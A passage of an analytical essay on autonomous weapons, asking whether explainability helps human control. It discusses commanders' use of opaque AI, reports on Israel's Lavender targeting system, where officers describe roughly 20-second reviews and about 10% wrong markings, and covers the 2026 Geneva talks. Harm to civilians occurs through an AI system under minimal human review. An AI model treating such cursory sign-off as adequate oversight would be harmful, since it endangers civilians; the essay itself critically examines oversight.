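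He accepts that people make mistakes too, but thinks armies can identify and learn from human errors more easily. Detailed records of a system's inputs and actions would narrow that difference.

Article 36's *'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability* goes further and calls for a legal requirement that people can explain how a weapon functions. The organisation, named after the rule on reviews, argues that opacity makes it harder to predict what a weapon will do and to hold anyone accountable, and that civilian law already imposes duties to explain automated decisions. Such a requirement would ban some weapons and give reviewers a standard for judging the rest.

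But requiring commanders to understand every weapon could rule out some that pose little danger to civilians. Wood mentions experimental AI pilots that have beaten people in simulated dogfights. These AI pilots are almost certainly opaque, but one fighting another jet at close range is unlikely to mistake a civilian for its target. A requirement that becomes stricter as the danger to civilians rises would suit such cases better.

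### Do explanations help in battle?

Wood doubts that explanations are much use to soldiers during an attack. If a weapon attacks without supervision, nobody is there to read them. Explaining its decisions in advance also works poorly because a network's output may depend on the angle, the temperature and the light, and a list of every combination would be too long to use.

A soldier who supervises the weapon and can stop it needs an explanation short enough to read in time. A short explanation leaves out many of the factors behind the output, perhaps including the one that caused a mistake. A longer one may take an engineer's training to understand. Wood also cites an example from Cynthia Rudin in which an image classifier produced two heat maps for a picture of a dog. The map showing evidence for a Siberian husky looked very similar to the map showing evidence for a flute. A soldier who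 saw only the husky map might have found it convincing, much as ordinary users accepted wrong answers in the experiments described earlier.

Wood also worries that armies will treat explanations as a substitute for training. They might assume that anyone who can read the explanations can operate any similar system, but users need to know how their particular system tends to behave. He still thinks explanations are valuable to the engineers who design a weapon or investigate its mistakes.

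These objections are strongest when soldiers have seconds to decide and weaker when planners have a day to examine a list of buildings, which is closer to the situation Sullivan describes. Wood also assumes that armies are trying to obey the law and will set their systems to miss some targets rather than attack civilians. If an army does neither, its soldiers' familiarity with the weapon will not protect anyone.

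Wood and Rebera focus on the commander's practical judgement, which they treat as a resource that can run out. They say that, by default, she should not use an opaque system. But suppose an enemy is massing aircraft and ground forces, and she can handle the threat only until another front opens. If she has no spare staff and no simpler system that would help enough, she may hand part of the work to an opaque one. She could let it sort surveillance images or shoot down incoming missiles and drones, and keep the other decisions for herself.

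Wood and Rebera add that a commander should not use an opaque system without at least some understanding of how it works, what mistakes it might make and how serious they would be. She needs that understanding to set sensible limits on the system's use. So even writers who put judgement ahead of explanation expect her to know something about the system, though much less than its developers do.

Their advice is hard to follow in a crisis. They give overload as the reason to use an opaque system, but also say that a tired commander should, if possible, wait until she has recovered before using one. She therefore has to decide on the limits before she is overloaded.

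### Twenty seconds per target

Reporting on the war in Gaza suggests that human review can involve very little. In April 2024, the magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language site Local Call published an investigation by Yuval Abraham, who had spoken to six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers described a system called Lavender, which rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to be militants, and said that in the first weeks of the war it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspects.

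One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before approving an attack, mostly to check that the target was a man. According to the officers, the army allowed much wider use of Lavender's list after checking a sample of several hundred names by hand and finding that the system was right about 90% of the time. Lavender sometimes marked police officers, relatives of militants, or people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant.

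The Israeli army disputed this account, saying that it did not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently to confirm that it complied with international law and the army's own rules. The anonymous officers described what they had done, while the army described what its rules required, so officers may not always have followed those rules. Records of how long each review took would help settle whether they did.

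If the 90% figure held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were wrongly marked. Checking that a target is a man would catch only the mistakes that involved women. An explanation could have helped catch some of the others. If the screen had shown that a man was on the list because of his phone, an officer could have checked who was using it now, but that takes longer than 20 seconds. An officer can review 180 names an hour at 20 seconds each, but only three at 20 minutes each. If the officers' account is accurate, lack of time hindered verification at least as much as the system's opacity did.

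### The Geneva text of September 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a binding agreement that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly.

The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supported a July draft that prohibited using a weapon if its effects could not be anticipated and limited as the law requires. The ICRC argues that this prohibition follows from the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks. The draft also required weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

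The ICRC gives separate reasons for banning autonomous weapons that target people. It finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which they would not seriously endanger civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also fears that police forces and criminals would use them. For other autonomous weapons, it wants to allow only targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. This rule would exclude a civilian bus, which can become a lawful target while it carries soldiers but may be carrying civilians again by the time a weapon finds it. The rule would also have excluded software that looks for propane tanks.

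A group of government experts adopted the final text by consensus in early September 2026. The text states that complying with international law requires human control and judgement, and it restricts weapons that cannot comply, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). But it no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. Human Rights Watch says that Russia, the United States and some other states insisted on weakening the text.

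Some of what those words meant may have survived. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records that the group's Dutch chair presented the text a week later and said its measures to reduce risk rested on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. That is close to requiring predictability, and an opaque weapon could meet it after enough testing. It does not clearly require that anyone can explain why the weapon selected a target.

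During the negotiations, one delegation welcomed predictability, explainability and traceability as foundations for meaningful human control, according to a United Nations transcript. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots argued that people cannot adequately understand a weapon's effects without these properties. That is true of predictability almost by definition, but less clearly true of explainability, as the tank network in the desert shows. Traceability helps investigators reconstruct an attack afterwards, but a commander might predict a weapon's effects without it.

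States also disagree about what human control means. The final wording refers to "control and human judgment". According to a United Nations transcript, Greece preferred an earlier version but accepted this one because it thought the text made clear that people exercise the control. Türkiye said, in another United Nations record, that the phrase sets no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control of a weapon. Human Rights Watch (2026) had asked negotiators to retain more specific measures that were in the draft, including assurances that only a person can change a weapon's targets and that people can deactivate the weapon.

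In 2024, Sullivan noticed a similar shift away from explanation. NATO's first AI strategy made explainability a core principle, but its revised strategy set no goals for achieving it. In a November 2023 declaration, the United States and other countries called for transparent methods, data and documentation, but an army could publish all of these without being able to explain any of its system's outputs.

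### Two more years of talks

The treaty's parties met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 to decide what to do with the text. Anews reports that they gave a group of experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Before the meeting, Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed negotiating binding rules, but the parties did not agree to negotiate a treaty. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that around 100 countries support binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel are among the opponents.

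Russia had given its reasons in September, in the meeting the United Nations recorded. It said that existing law already applies fully to weapons that use AI, and that it had heard no convincing argument for further restrictions. It also claimed that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm war causes, and it wanted each state to choose its own form of human control. Austria replied that humans must always remain in control, and that many different national interpretations could undermine the law. Weapons reviews illustrate Austria's concern, because two states could test the same opaque weapon, set different limits on its use, and both say they had followed Article 36.

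Russia's claim about reducing harm may be true in some cases, since a more accurate weapon could kill fewer civilians than a frightened soldier would. But it does not show that states should be free to use weapons whose effects they cannot anticipate. To show that a weapon reduces harm, an army needs the kind of evidence about its behaviour that a ban on unpredictable weapons would require.

The treaty's parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*. Brazil's ambassador complained that technology was moving faster than diplomacy. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a significant achievement and said a binding agreement was still possible. The ICRC called the conference a missed opportunity, noting that 163 states at the UN General Assembly had backed a call for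 negotiations a month earlier. Until states agree on new rules, each government decides how much its weapons reviewers must understand.
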